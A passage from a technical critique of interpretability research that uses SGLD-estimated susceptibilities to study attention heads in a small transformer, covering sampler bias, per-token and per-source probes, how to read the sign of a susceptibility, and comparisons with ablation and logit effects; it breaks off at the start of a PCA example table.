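The one-weight model gives an estimate of the size of these errors, because its update can be solved exactly. Let κ = nβa + γ. Each step multiplies the distance from the checkpoint by 1 − εκ/2 and adds noise of variance ε, so the variance settles at 1/(κ(1 − εκ/4)) instead of the correct 1/κ. With the published settings and a = 2, κ is 360 and the variance is 10% too large. The LLC estimate is proportional to the variance, so it is also 10% too large, but the susceptibility depends on the variance squared and is 21%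 too large. For a = 20, the susceptibility is 66% too large. Above a curvature of about 123, the chain overshoots further at each step and diverges. This calculation uses exact gradients, and random batches add further noise.

Successive draws are also correlated. At a = 2 each step preserves 82% of the distance from the checkpoint, so 200 draws from a chain estimate the average of w² about as precisely as 39 independent draws would. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that SGLD samples are correlated and that averaging over several chains only partly helps. They list no burn-in, the initial draws discarded because they still depend on the starting point. This omission matters little with such a strong tether, because the starting point's influence fades within a few dozen steps.

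A weaker tether has the opposite problem. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs with the same nβ of 30, but with γ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.00005. They ran eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. In the one-weight model with a = 2, these settings almost eliminate the step-size error, but the chain moves so slowly that its remaining 1,500 draws are worth about two independent ones. Carroll and colleagues chose the step size by looking for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the LLC estimate hardly changes.

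*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the LLC of the same trained model while changing only the sampler settings, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. At each of several step sizes, the relation between the estimate and γ was log-linear. The paper concludes that estimates should be compared only when the settings are the same, and that exact comparison with theoretical values is difficult. The LLC is the average of K, whereas a susceptibility is a covariance that involves K, but there is no reason to expect a susceptibility to be less sensitive to the settings.

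Checking a sampler requires a model whose correct answer is known. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built such a benchmark from deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity in between. The true LLCs of these networks are known from Aoyagi's 2024 work. A sampler that recovers the LLC has captured at least that aspect of the local posterior's shape. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong values with no visible sign of failure. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, was steadier on both the benchmark and an attention head.

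This counts against the common way of choosing settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, for example, sweeps over step size, nβ and γ at several checkpoints and judges the results mainly from plots of the loss along the chain. It leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work. Such a plot can show that a chain diverges, but it may not show that a chain has settled on the wrong distribution.

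Baker and colleagues got their original results on the small model with plain SGLD, the less reliable sampler. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) switched to preconditioned SGLD, usually implemented as RMSProp-SGLD, to analyse 780,000 tokens in *Towards Spectroscopy*. Preconditioning shrinks the steps in steep directions, where the one-weight calculation gives the largest errors, but it doesn't make the sampler exact. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also uses preconditioned SGLD, and describes an expected bias that depends on the step size and persists in long chains.

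The most direct test so far is of a close relative of the susceptibility, the Bayesian influence function, which is the covariance between the losses on two data points. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) compared this covariance with leave-one-out retraining in a small deep linear network. Leave-one-out retraining removes a data point, trains the network again and measures how the loss on another point changes. The paper first narrowed the settings to those that gave the correct LLC, then swept over step size, β and γ. The correlation with retraining varied smoothly over the sweep, which suggests that the agreement did not depend on a single setting. RMSProp-SGLD again did better than plain SGLD. The published comparison is a best case, because it uses the settings with the highest correlation (β = 1,000, a step size of 0.001 and γ = 5,000). The network was also small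 enough to retrain repeatedly and had a known LLC to tune against, whereas the transformer's LLC is unknown.

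## Tilting toward a source and toward a single token

To estimate a susceptibility, Baker and colleagues tilt the data either toward a whole source, such as court opinions, or toward a single token y in a context x. A source's susceptibility is the average of the susceptibilities of its tokens.

### From tokens to sources

When the probe distribution puts all its weight on one pair (x, y), the probe loss is the per-token loss, written ℓ_xy here. The covariance formula then gives the per-token susceptibility,

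χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

A source q' is a distribution over such pairs, and its loss is the average of ℓ_xy over them. The covariance with an average is the average of the covariances, so

χ(q') = E_q'[χ_xy],

where E_q' stands for the average over pairs drawn from q'. A tilt toward the training distribution itself gives zero, so E_q[χ_xy] = 0. A partial mixture, with a share δh of the source and 1 − δh of the training data, therefore has the susceptibility

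(1 − δh) · 0 + δh · E_q'[χ_xy] = δh · E_q'[χ_xy].

The one-weight model gives a check. Its probes with curvature 6 and curvature 1 had susceptibilities of −0.00111 and +0.00028. A source that mixes them equally has curvature 3.5, for which the formula gives −0.00042, the average of the two susceptibilities.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the per-token susceptibility χ_xy as a density. Integrating it over a probe gives the probe's susceptibility, just as integrating a solid's density over a region gives the region's mass. For a token type, the per-pattern susceptibility is the mean of χ_xy over a set of pairs, such as all induction tokens in a sample. It is therefore the susceptibility for a tilt toward that set with equal weight on every pair.

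Because the average is zero, a head's susceptibilities to the sources also sum to zero when each is weighted by that source's share of the training data. A head that responds positively to some sources must therefore respond negatively to others.

The thirteen Pile subsets used as probes are:

- scholarly text: ArXiv papers, PubMed Central papers, PubMed abstracts, PhilPapers (philosophy) and NIH ExPorter (grant abstracts);
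- legal text: FreeLaw (court opinions) and USPTO Backgrounds (patents);
- web text: Pile-CC (pages from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web), Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and HackerNews;
- other: the Enron emails and DM Mathematics (generated maths problems).

The GitHub sample in the worked cases below comes from CodeParrot's github-code, a public collection separate from the Pile. The Pile's own GitHub subset may contain a different mix of languages and file types.

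### Checking the average against the direct estimate

Baker and colleagues estimated each source's susceptibility directly from the mixed dataset, and also by averaging the per-token values for that source. They then plotted the averages against the direct estimates, with one point per head and source. The algebra gives an expected slope of 10 because the direct estimate uses δh = 0.1. The best-fitting line has a slope of 9.794, and the correlation is 0.958.

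The two ways of computing the same quantity give nearly the same answer, although they use different numbers of draws and different batch sizes. The answer could still be wrong, because both estimates come from the same sampler with the same tether, and an error in the sampled distribution would affect both and leave the correlation high.

An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.817 and a slope of 15.992. The net sum of the per-token values for head 0:1 on GitHub was −86,559 in that version and is −65,797 in the current one. For head 0:0, it went from +17,816 to +26,219. Both sums kept their signs, but their sizes changed by about a quarter for head 0:1 and about a half for head 0:0. The revision may also have changed the estimator, so these changes don't cleanly measure sampling noise, but they are a reason to treat individual values as rough.

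Individual heads can also deviate from the line. Scaling the per-token average by 0.1 gives +0.016 for head 0:0 on GitHub, within the directly estimated range of 0.01 to 0.02. For head 0:1 it gives −0.040, while the direct estimate is between −0.05 and −0.06. The scaled averages have the right signs and rank the two heads correctly, but the magnitude for head 0:1 is a fifth to a third too small.

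### Why Common Crawl gives almost nothing

A source that resembles the training mixture should have a susceptibility near zero. Baker and colleagues designed their mixing procedure to be consistent with this. It replaces every tenth context of the training sample with the context at the same position in the probe sample, so a probe sample identical to the training sample leaves it unchanged.

The susceptibilities for Common Crawl are indeed small, in some cases ten times smaller than for other sources. One might suppose that its tokens each produce little response, but they don't. These are the totals over about 164,000 tokens per source:

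| Head and source | Positive values | Negative values | Net sum | Average per token × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0, Common Crawl | +128,026 | −130,095 | −2,069 | −0.001 |
| 0:0, GitHub | +171,561 | −145,342 | +26,219 | +0.016 |
| 0:1, GitHub | +139,458 | −205,255 | −65,797 | −0.040 |

(The table in which the paper compares head 0:0 on the two sources misprints both net sums. The ones here follow from its own totals.)

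For head 0:0, the positive and negative totals for Common Crawl are each at least three quarters as large as for GitHub. They almost cancel, so the net total is less than 1% of the combined magnitude, compared with about 8% for GitHub. Baker and colleagues compare this to ordinary matter, in which very large positive and negative charges balance to leave almost no net charge.

They suggest that the values are small because Common Crawl makes up 18% of the Pile, but this overlap reduces the response by only 18%. L already includes the Common Crawl loss with a weight of 0.18, so ΔL is 0.82 times the gap between the loss on Common Crawl and the loss on the rest of the Pile. The values must be small mostly because the head's average response to general web text is nearly the same as its average response to the rest of the Pile.

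Such a small remainder is also hard to estimate. The average for head 0:0 on Common Crawl is −0.013 per token, before the factor of 0.1, while the individual values have a typical size of about 1.6. Even if all 164,000 tokens were independent draws, the sampling error of the average would be at least 0.004. The real error is probably larger because the tokens come from only 160 contexts and are not independent, so the sign of the average could be wrong.

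Tilting toward Common Crawl also distinguishes the heads poorly. Baker and colleagues write that it is not enough to "break the symmetry" between them. The tokens with the largest positive values are much the same for most heads: the marks that separate keys from values in a dictionary, an opening brace with a quotation mark, an equals sign with a quotation mark, and the "://" in web addresses.

### Why head 0:1 stands out on code

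At the end of training, head 0:1 has a clearly lower susceptibility for GitHub than the other heads, but it is not an outlier for FreeLaw or HackerNews. A single susceptibility for a whole source doesn't show why, so Baker and colleagues compared 0:1 with 0:0 token by token.

The net sums of the two heads differ by about 92,000. Smaller positive values in 0:1 account for 32,000 of this, and negative values of larger magnitude account for the other 60,000. The analysis focused on the negative values because the question was why 0:1 is so negative.

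For both heads, the space token contributes the most to the negative total, about ten times as much as the next token. It occurs roughly 43,000 times in the GitHub sample, making up more than a quarter of the tokens. Its mean susceptibility is −1.49 for head 0:0 and −1.89 for head 0:1, with standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.73. Multiplied by the number of spaces, these means account for about 44% of the negative total for head 0:0 and 39% for head 0:1.

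The two means differ by 0.40, which adds up to about 17,000 across 43,000 spaces. That is 29% of the 60,000 gap in the negative values, or 19% of the full gap of 92,000. The remaining 43,000 of the negative gap is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a primary reason for the outlier is that 0:1 responds more strongly to spaces, which are more frequent in GitHub than elsewhere. The FreeLaw sample contains about 32,000 spaces and the HackerNews sample about 16,000.

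The first half of this explanation is better supported than the second. If the two heads also differed by 0.40 per space in court opinions, the spaces in FreeLaw would produce a gap of about 13,000, only about 4,000 less than in GitHub. That difference is under 5% of the 92,000 gap between the heads on GitHub, so the frequency of spaces can't be the main reason why 0:1 stands out there and not on FreeLaw. The heads may differ more on spaces in indented code than on spaces in legal prose, or other tokens may matter more. Comparing the mean for spaces in FreeLaw with the mean in GitHub would help decide between these explanations.

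On GitHub, an equals sign followed by a quotation mark has the largest positive value for nearly every head, but the other tokens differ between heads. The most negative ones vary widely, and include "of" and "in" for head 1:3 and the attribute name "role" inside HTML tags for head 1:7.

### One token, two kinds of context

The account of head 0:1 treats all spaces alike, which is reasonable because the values for spaces are well below zero relative to their spread. Other tokens behave differently depending on the tokens before them.

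For head 0:0, the values for the token "to" in the ArXiv sample form two separate clusters. The positive cluster consists of ordinary uses of the word, and the negative cluster consists of uses in LaTeX, the markup for typesetting mathematics, where "\to" produces an arrow, as in "N → ∞". The values in the GitHub sample divide the same way, and the positive cluster again consists of "to" in English sentences.

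For head 1:7, the values for the slash form two clusters in HackerNews. They are typically positive in web addresses, such as "npr.org/sections/". Baker and colleagues describe the typical negative instances as "either/or" constructions, and one of their examples is "saving/committing", with a value of −2.76. But another is "hashicorp/go-multierror", the name of a code repository. In the Enron emails, slashes in web addresses are again positive. The other cluster is larger and closer to zero, and it includes internal addresses such as "Kay Mann/Corp/Enron" and dates such as "11/09/2000". The examples fit a division between web addresses and everything else better than one between web addresses and "either/or" constructions.

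These cases come from a few selected tokens, so they show that bimodal responses occur but not how common they are. When responses are bimodal, a token's average can be misleading. The mean for "to" on ArXiv depends on the ratio of formulas to prose in the sample, and it may lie between the clusters, where few occurrences fall. Two sources that contain "to" equally often can still get very different contributions from it.

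*Towards Spectroscopy* found similar divisions in Pythia-14M, a different model with a different tokeniser. When tokens are grouped by similar responses, slashes used for division, slashes in dates, and slashes in paths and web addresses fall into different groups. So do full stops used as decimal points, at the ends of statements, and in abbreviations such as "U.S.".

The same paper gives a theoretical explanation for this. The probabilities q(y | x) form a table with one row per context and one column per next token. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into modes, each of which couples a pattern of contexts to a pattern of continuations. In a simplified example where a full stop can come before either a capitalised word or a newline, there are two modes, one for the average mixture of the two continuations and one for the contrast between them. A context that consistently leads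 to a newline loads heavily on the contrast mode, unlike an ambiguous one.

The per-token susceptibility is then a weighted sum over pairs of modes,

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄.

The weights s_αβ, which depend only on the data, measure how much each pair of modes accounts for y following x. The responses χ_αβ depend on the model, and the constant χ̄ makes the average susceptibility over the training data zero. Two occurrences of a slash that follow their contexts for different reasons have different weights, so their susceptibilities can even have opposite signs.

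On this account, even a single token is an "impure probe", because it excites a mixture of modes. Researchers can't use the modes as probes on real text, since computing them would require the full table q(y | x), which nobody knows. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect similar uses to get similar values. The division of the slashes is consistent with the formula but does not test it directly.

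### Choosing a probe

A whole source is easy to name and takes little compute to evaluate, but it mixes many of the token types that Wang and colleagues distinguish. The number for GitHub combines spaces, brackets, variable names and the English of comments, and finding out which of them matter can take a lot of work, as it did for head 0:1. Averaging over a token type removes some of this ambiguity, but a type defined only by its characters can still combine different uses, as with "to" and "/".

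The scale of h is arbitrary, so the size of a source's susceptibility is of limited use for comparing sources. For example, a probe that is half code and half training data gives every head exactly half the susceptibility it has for pure code. If a head has a larger susceptibility for GitHub than for PubMed abstracts, it could therefore mean that the head responds more to code, or only that code is further from the training mixture.

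The factor is the same for all heads, so comparisons between heads within one source still hold. Baker and colleagues note that dividing by δh would be natural, and it would put all their mixture estimates on the scale of the definition. The sources still wouldn't be comparable, because they would lie at different distances from the training data.

A probe must differ enough from the training data to be informative. Common Crawl is too similar to it to separate the heads. In the plots in the paper's earlier version, the heads are further apart on GitHub and FreeLaw than on HackerNews, particularly in layer 1.

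Baker and colleagues point out that a checkpoint near a minimum of the ordinary loss may not be near a minimum of the loss on a probe far from the training data. They give this as a reason to tilt toward a mixture with a small share of the source. The mixture is closer to the training data, so the checkpoint is more likely to be near a minimum of the mixture's loss. But a share of 0.1 divides the susceptibility by ten and changes nothing else.

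The size of the tilt that the susceptibility can describe depends on the distance to the probe's minimum. In the one-weight model with a = 2, c = 6, nβ = 30 and no tether, suppose first that the probe loss has a slope of 1 at the checkpoint. The susceptibility of −0.00111 predicts that a tilt of 1% lowers the average of the observable by 0.00033, and the exact change is a drop of 0.00030. If the slope is 10 instead, as for a probe whose minimum is much further away, the susceptibility is still −0.00111 because the slope cancels. But the exact change is now a rise of 0.0021, because the tilt moves the centre of the posterior by 0.049 and the observable increases with the square of that shift. The derivative at h = 0 is correct in both cases, but for the distant probe it gives the wrong direction for a tilt of only 1%.

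The sample for each source has 160 contexts, so a few documents can supply the most extreme values. In FreeLaw, pieces of the word "Odyssey" are among the most positive tokens for most heads. This is the name of a shipwreck in a legal dispute between the United States, Spain and Peru. "Holiday", the name of a defendant in a murder case, also appears on these lists. These values are weak evidence about legal language in general, though they affect an average over 164,000 tokens less than they affect a list of the top few.

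Baker and colleagues also found that average per-token susceptibilities generally increase with context length, most steeply for heads 1:0 to 1:5 from length 10 onwards. Their definition of q weights every context length equally, so a probe made of short snippets would differ from the training distribution even if it contained the same kind of language. Probes should therefore use contexts of equal length unless the aim is to study length.

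Tokenisation affects all of these comparisons. The small model's truncated vocabulary produces separate space tokens, which strongly affect the GitHub result. A tokeniser with single tokens for long runs of spaces would count an indentation once, so spacing would contribute less to the source's average. Splitting words has a similar effect. In the patents sample, a piece of "wavelength" has the largest positive value for all sixteen heads, while a larger vocabulary might keep the word whole. Baker and colleagues also attribute the difference between opening and closing brackets in their token types to the tokeniser. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so the same text gives different pairs (x, y), and per-token values from the two models are for different units of text.

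## What the sign of a susceptibility means

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative per-token susceptibility to mean that the component expresses the token, helping the model predict that y follows x. They interpret a positive value to mean that the component suppresses the token, either by lowering its probability directly or by favouring a different continuation. They describe their lists of the most extreme tokens for each head as largely a "catalogue of suppression".

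By definition, a negative susceptibility means only that slightly tilting the data distribution toward the token lowers the posterior average of φ_C, and a positive one means only that the tilt raises it. Concluding that a head helps or opposes a prediction requires a further argument.

In a simple magnet, the field acts on the magnetisation, which is also the quantity measured, so the susceptibility is proportional to a variance and can't be negative. This doesn't carry over to a network, where the tilt acts through the loss on the token but the observable is the rise in the ordinary loss. These are different functions, so their covariance, and hence the susceptibility, can have either sign.

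### The argument for expression and suppression

Suppose a context contains "black cat" and later "black", and the next token is "cat" again. Small random changes to the weights of the induction head 1:6 make it worse at matching repeated tokens. This raises the loss on the second "cat" and also the loss on ordinary text, which contains many repeats. The two losses covary positively, so the susceptibility is negative, because its definition puts a minus sign in front of the covariance.

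If a head has learned that "hole" often follows "black", changes that weaken it also raise the ordinary loss, but they lower the loss on "cat" after "black" because "hole" becomes less likely. The covariance is negative, so the susceptibility is positive.

The table below gives an example with invented numbers. Only the head's weights change in the four draws, which raise the ordinary loss by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The last column is minus the covariance between the rise in ordinary loss and the token's loss relative to the ordinary loss.

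| Token | Its loss at the four draws | Its rise per unit of ordinary loss | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly helped by the head | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 10 | −0.00113 |
| Opposed by the head | 1.50, 1.48, 1.46, 1.44 | −2 | +0.00038 |
| Slightly helped by the head | 0.500, 0.505, 0.510, 0.515 | 0.5 | +0.00006 |

The last row doesn't fit the proposed reading. Damage to the head makes this token harder to predict, so the head helps with it, but the susceptibility is positive. This is because the definition subtracts the ordinary loss from the token's loss. The sign therefore changes at a slope of 1, where the two losses rise equally fast, and not at a slope of 0, where the head stops helping. Likewise, the one-weight model's probe with curvature 1 had a susceptibility of +0.00028, even though random movements of the weight raise that probe's loss on average.

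Baker and colleagues make their argument for standardised values, after subtracting column means. In the response matrix each column belongs to a head and each row to a token in context. The susceptibility splits into two covariances,

χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy] + Cov[φ_C, L],

and the covariance with L is the same for every token. Subtracting a head's mean over all the tokens removes it, leaving only the covariance with the token's own loss, which is the one the argument is about.

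But the subtraction also removes the mean of the remaining covariance. A standardised value of zero therefore means that the head's response to a token equals its average over the sampled tokens, not that the head has no response. A head that helped with every token in the sample would still get positive values for the tokens it helped least. Baker and colleagues draw 20,000 tokens from each dataset, so small datasets count as much as large ones. The susceptibilities average to zero only over the training mixture, so their average over this sample can differ from zero.

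The printed version of the argument has two slips that could confuse a reader who checks it. First, it drops the constant L(w*) from the observable. That would be fine for an ordinary function, but here the constant multiplies a delta function, which does covary with the token's loss. The estimator keeps the constant, so the results are unaffected. Second, the table that summarises the reading uses the opposite sign convention from the equation above it. *Embryology of a Language Model* restates the reading directly for χ, with the signs as given here, and applies it to values without the column means removed.

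Even in the best case, the sign only compares a token with the average token. "Expression" is a fair name for a clearly negative value, because the token's loss rises faster than the average loss when the head is damaged. But a positive value is not enough to show "suppression".

### A term that all the heads share

The table assumed that only the head's weights move. The full susceptibility also has the second term derived earlier, which depends on how the token's loss responds to noise in the other weights. In the notation of the estimator, where D is the token's loss minus the ordinary loss at a given draw,

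χ̂ = −Cov_C[K, D] + mean_C(K) · ( mean_all(D) − mean_C(D) ).

The table shows the covariance Cov_C[K, D], and the argument for expression and suppression applies only to this covariance. The bracket in the second term measures how much worse the model gets at this token, compared with the average token, when noise affects all the weights and not just the head's.

The bracket is nearly the same for every head, because the average over a single head should be small compared with the average over the whole model. The typical distance from the checkpoint grows with the square root of the number of weights, so if the tether alone set the size of the noise, the whole-model chains would end up about ten times as far from the checkpoint as the single-head chains.

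A token is fragile if its loss rises more than the average token's loss when the weights are noisy, and robust if its loss rises less. The shared term is positive for fragile tokens and negative for robust ones, regardless of what the head does.

The shared term follows from the definition of a susceptibility, as the formula in Elliott and Murfet's primer shows, so better sampling would not remove it. Their consistency theorem in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* is for the same quantity, including the shared term, so even an ideal estimator would converge to it.

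A toy model, which extends the earlier one-weight example to a component of any size, gives an idea of how large the shared term is. The calculation is an inference from the published formulas, not a result from the papers, and no test on a real model supports it here. Suppose a component has m weights and the rest of the model has N. Every weight has curvature a in the ordinary loss and curvature c in the token's loss, and the checkpoint is a minimum. Each weight then has posterior variance 1/P, where P = nβa + γ, and the pieces are

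- −Cov_C[K, D] = −ma(c − a)/(2P²),
- mean_C(K) = ma/(2P),
- mean_all(D) − mean_C(D) = N(c − a)/(2P).

Multiplying the last two and adding the covariance gives

χ = ma(c − a)(N − 2)/(4P²).

For a fragile token, c is greater than a. The susceptibility is negative when the component is the entire model (N = 0), as it must be under the expression reading. As before, it is zero with two outside weights and positive with more, regardless of the component's size m and the strength of the tether. With one weight in the component, a = 2, c = 6 and the published values of nβ and γ, the covariance within the component is −0.00003 however many weights are outside it. With a hundred weights outside, the total is +0.0015. For a robust token, all these signs reverse.

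Real weights differ, and many of them barely affect the loss, so N can't simply be the 3.3 million weights outside a head. The local learning coefficient (LLC) gives a more useful condition. If the losses are still quadratic but the curvature differs from weight to weight, and the token's loss rises by the same multiple of the ordinary loss in every direction, then the shared term outweighs the component's own covariance whenever the LLC estimate for the whole model exceeds the estimate for the component by more than 1. Checking this condition requires LLC estimates for the whole model and for single heads at comparable settings.

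The toy model's weakest assumption is the one about a common multiple. If a token depends only on one head, noise in the other weights hardly affects it, and the head's own covariance can determine the sign. The toy model also ignores interactions between weights and the slope that remains when a checkpoint is not at a minimum.

### Evidence from the induction heads

Researchers know from attention patterns what induction heads do, so we can use them to test this interpretation of the sign. If it is right, an induction head should have negative susceptibilities on induction tokens.

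Baker and colleagues compare the distribution of susceptibilities on all tokens in patent text with the distribution on induction tokens alone. The values on induction tokens shift in the positive direction for heads 1:0 to 1:5, and less, but still significantly, for head 1:6. Taken literally, this shift means that a head that copies repeated tokens is closer to suppressing them than to suppressing ordinary tokens.

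Baker and colleagues' main illustration shows the same thing in a single document. The susceptibilities of some heads rise on repeated sequences such as "Prior Art" in a patent, and Baker and colleagues present these values as suppression of induction patterns.

A term shared by all heads would explain the smaller shift in 1:6. Predicting a repeat requires previous-token heads and induction heads to work together, so noise across the whole model could damage predictions of these tokens more than most. This would add a positive contribution to every head, which the induction heads' own negative covariance would only partly cancel.

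Another explanation is consistent with the original reading. Head 1:6 is less of a pure induction head than 1:7, so it could help with repeats in some contexts and oppose them in others, and patent text might contain more of the contexts where it opposes them. Comparing the two heads' covariances without the shared term would help distinguish the explanations.

On GitHub code, the average response of head 0:0 is positive and that of head 0:1 is negative. The shared term has the same sign in every head, so it can't produce this difference on its own. The heads' own covariances must be large enough to affect the sign, at least for some probes.

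### Which readings survive

The shared term casts doubt on any conclusion drawn from a sign that all heads share. Baker and colleagues find that most heads respond similarly to most tokens, with positive susceptibilities for word endings, induction patterns and right delimiters and negative ones for word starts and spaces. This common pattern dominates the variance of the response matrix. Wang and colleagues describe the tokens at one end of the pattern as broadly suppressed and those at the other as broadly expressed. If the shared term produces the pattern, the tokens are instead ordered from fragile to robust, which would still be a fact about the model but would not show that heads promote or suppress a continuation.

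The pattern alone doesn't show that the shared term is responsible. Heads could have similar covariances of their own, for example because damaging any head worsens the same difficult predictions.

Comparing the susceptibilities of two heads is safer than reading their signs, as a version of the toy model with a hundred weights illustrates. Each head is one weight, a is 2 for every weight, and the token has curvature 6 for half the weights and 2 for the other half. The token has curvature 6 for head A, so it depends on A more than the average token does. It has curvature 2 for head B, so it depends on B exactly as much as the average token does. At the published settings, A's susceptibility is +0.00073 and B's is +0.00077. The positive signs would wrongly suggest that both heads suppress the token, but A's lower value correctly identifies it as the head the token depends on more.

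Raw differences between heads can still mislead, because mean_C(K) multiplies the shared term and varies by head. For example, the mean susceptibility of the space token on GitHub is 27% larger in magnitude for head 0:1 than for head 0:0. This could be because 0:1 has a special role in predicting spaces, or because the shared term dominates and mean_C(K) is 27% larger in 0:1. Dividing each head's values by their standard deviation removes such differences in scale.

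The shared term varies from token to token, so neither this division nor subtracting the column means removes it. A later step, used in *Towards Spectroscopy*, subtracts each token's mean across the heads, but this removes only the part of the term that is equal in all the columns.

After that step, the values for a token sum to zero over the heads, so some heads must have positive values even if all of them help. A positive value now means that the head favours the token less than the average head does. The values still show that the induction heads favour repeated pairs more than the multigram heads do, but not whether the multigram heads oppose repeats.

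Testing the shared term directly would require no new sampling, because the chains that produce the susceptibilities already record each token's loss when only the head moves and when everything moves. One can use these losses to compute Cov_C[K, D] and the shared term separately for every head and token, then check whether the signs common to all heads remain in the covariance alone.

### Comparison with loss and ablation

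Baker and colleagues checked whether susceptibilities merely repeat simpler measurements, such as the per-token loss at the checkpoint and the change in that loss after zero ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros. They tested heads 0:0 and 1:2, mainly on GitHub code and generated mathematics problems, and found negligible correlations between susceptibilities and these measurements. In a court opinion, the positive susceptibilities of head 1:4 pick out the induction pattern, but the ablation results and the original losses do not show it.

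They take this as evidence that the signal is not redundant. The weak correlation with the loss rules out one trivial explanation, that positive values mark tokens the model already predicts well. It doesn't rule out fragility, meaning how much the loss changes under noise, because two tokens with the same loss can differ greatly in fragility.

The weak correlation with ablation is a bigger problem for the proposed reading. If negative values identify tokens that a head helps to predict, deleting the head should usually make those tokens harder to predict and tokens with positive values easier. A correct measure of expression and suppression would therefore partly overlap with ablation results, at least for heads with a clear role.

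The mismatch may arise because ablation and susceptibilities test changes of different sizes. SGLD makes small changes around the trained weights, whereas zero ablation removes a head's entire output and puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The shared term is another possible reason. If most of the variation in a head's values comes from a term unrelated to that head, those values should correlate weakly with any measurement specific to the head. Subtracting each token's mean across heads would help distinguish the two explanations, because it should increase the correlation with ablation if the shared term is the cause.

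The comparison is also small, and it excludes the heads whose roles are best understood. Neither 0:0 nor 1:2 is an induction head, a previous-token head or the current-token head.

### Comparison with direct effects on the logits

A head also has a direct effect on the model's output. Its output matrix writes into the running vector, and the unembedding matrix converts that vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The product of the two matrices shows how much each of the head's internal output dimensions contributes to each token's logit. Earlier work uses such products to identify prediction neurons, which strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and suppression neurons, which strongly lower them.

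Baker and colleagues tested whether a negative average susceptibility for a token goes with a positive average entry in that token's row of the matrix product. They plotted one against the other for each of the sixteen heads. The fits explained almost none of the variance, and the slopes were tiny and differed in sign between heads, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis.

This test could hardly have succeeded, even if the sign reading is correct, because the internal dimensions of an attention head have no preferred sign. Reversing the sign of a dimension in both the output matrix and the matrix that feeds it changes the average over the row, but the model still computes exactly the same function. Whether a dimension raises or lowers a logit depends on what the head writes there in a particular context. The average is more meaningful for neurons in an MLP layer, whose large activations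 are positive.

A fairer test would calculate how much the head's actual output at each position adds to the correct token's logit, and compare this with the susceptibility for the same token in the same context. It would still miss the indirect effects of layer 0 heads such as 0:1, which contribute to the induction circuit mainly by passing information to layer 1.

### Influence functions

The sign is easier to interpret when the observable is another sample's loss. Suppose one adds a new sample to the training data with a small weight h, and tracks the loss on a test sample. The susceptibility is then

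χ = −Cov[ℓ_test, ℓ_new],

with both losses averaged over the same posterior. This is the Bayesian influence function, up to a factor that depends on β. A negative value means that giving the new sample more weight lowers the expected loss on the test sample, so the new sample helps. A positive value means that it hurts.

The shared term doesn't arise here because the observable is an ordinary function of all the weights, with no delta function. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports agreement with leave-one-out retraining, which also gives this sign some experimental support.

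The ordinary loss is an average over all samples, so a component's own covariance term, −Cov_C[K, ℓ_xy], is the average influence, in the sense of influence functions, between the token and the rest of the training data when only the component's weights can change. It is negative when changes to the component that lower the loss on the token also tend to lower the loss on ordinary text. It is positive when such changes tend to raise the loss on ordinary text, and this conflict over the component's weights is close to what suppression should mean. The susceptibility also subtracts the average over tokens and adds the shared term, and either step can change the sign.

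### Known cases of suppression

A head could plausibly oppose a correct prediction, since suppression occurs in other language models. Baker and colleagues list several examples. Olsson and colleagues described anti-induction heads in 2022, and a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between names found negative name-mover heads, which make the model less likely to copy an earlier name. In 2024 McDougall and colleagues found that one head in the same model inhibits copying more generally, which they called copy suppression. Yan and Jia reported in 2025 that models answer some factual questions by promoting many answers and then suppressing some of them.

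The proposed reading should work for a copy-suppression head. Noise in the head makes the correct token more likely when copying is right, as it is on induction tokens, and makes the model worse when copying is wrong. The head's own covariance on induction tokens is therefore clearly positive, and ablation should lead to the same conclusion. Computing the head's susceptibilities with and without the shared term would test the reading on a case where the answer is already known.

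These examples also bear on the disagreement with ablation because of self-repair. When researchers delete a head, later layers often compensate for part of the loss, so the ablation understates what the head did. Rushing and Nanda (2024) suggest that "repair" may be the wrong description, since ablation tests the model in states it doesn't normally reach.

Self-repair could hide the role of head 0:0, which has a layer of heads after it. It is a poor explanation for head 1:2, whose susceptibilities are just as unrelated to the ablation results. That head is in the last layer, followed only by a normalisation step and the unembedding.

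In the two-layer model, suppression of induction patterns also cannot work like copy suppression in GPT-2 small, which is a reaction to what earlier layers already predict. The induction heads and the multigram heads 1:0 to 1:5 are in the same layer and read the same running vector, so a multigram head cannot react to the induction heads' output. If a multigram head opposes the second "cat", it must do so through what it predicts independently, such as "hole" after "black".

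## The response matrix: finding groups of heads and the token types they answer to

The sign of one head's susceptibility to one token is hard to interpret, but comparisons between heads are safer. Baker and colleagues compare many heads at once by analysing the whole response matrix. Each row can stand for a single token in its context or for a whole source, such as GitHub code. They call this analysis structural inference, after physics, where researchers treat a material's internal structure as whatever causes the patterns in its responses to outside fields.

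Heads that do similar work should have similar columns, and tokens that the model predicts in similar ways should have similar rows. The main table has more than a quarter of a million rows, so Baker and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) to look for these patterns.

### Principal component analysis

PCA treats each row as a point in a space with one axis per head. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on, until there are as many directions as heads. These directions are the principal components. A component's loadings, one per head, give its direction in terms of the heads' axes. A row's score is its position along the component. A component's share of the variance is the spread along it as a fraction of the total spread.

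The following example, with invented numbers, has two heads and four tokens.

| Token | Head A | Head B | Average | Half of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
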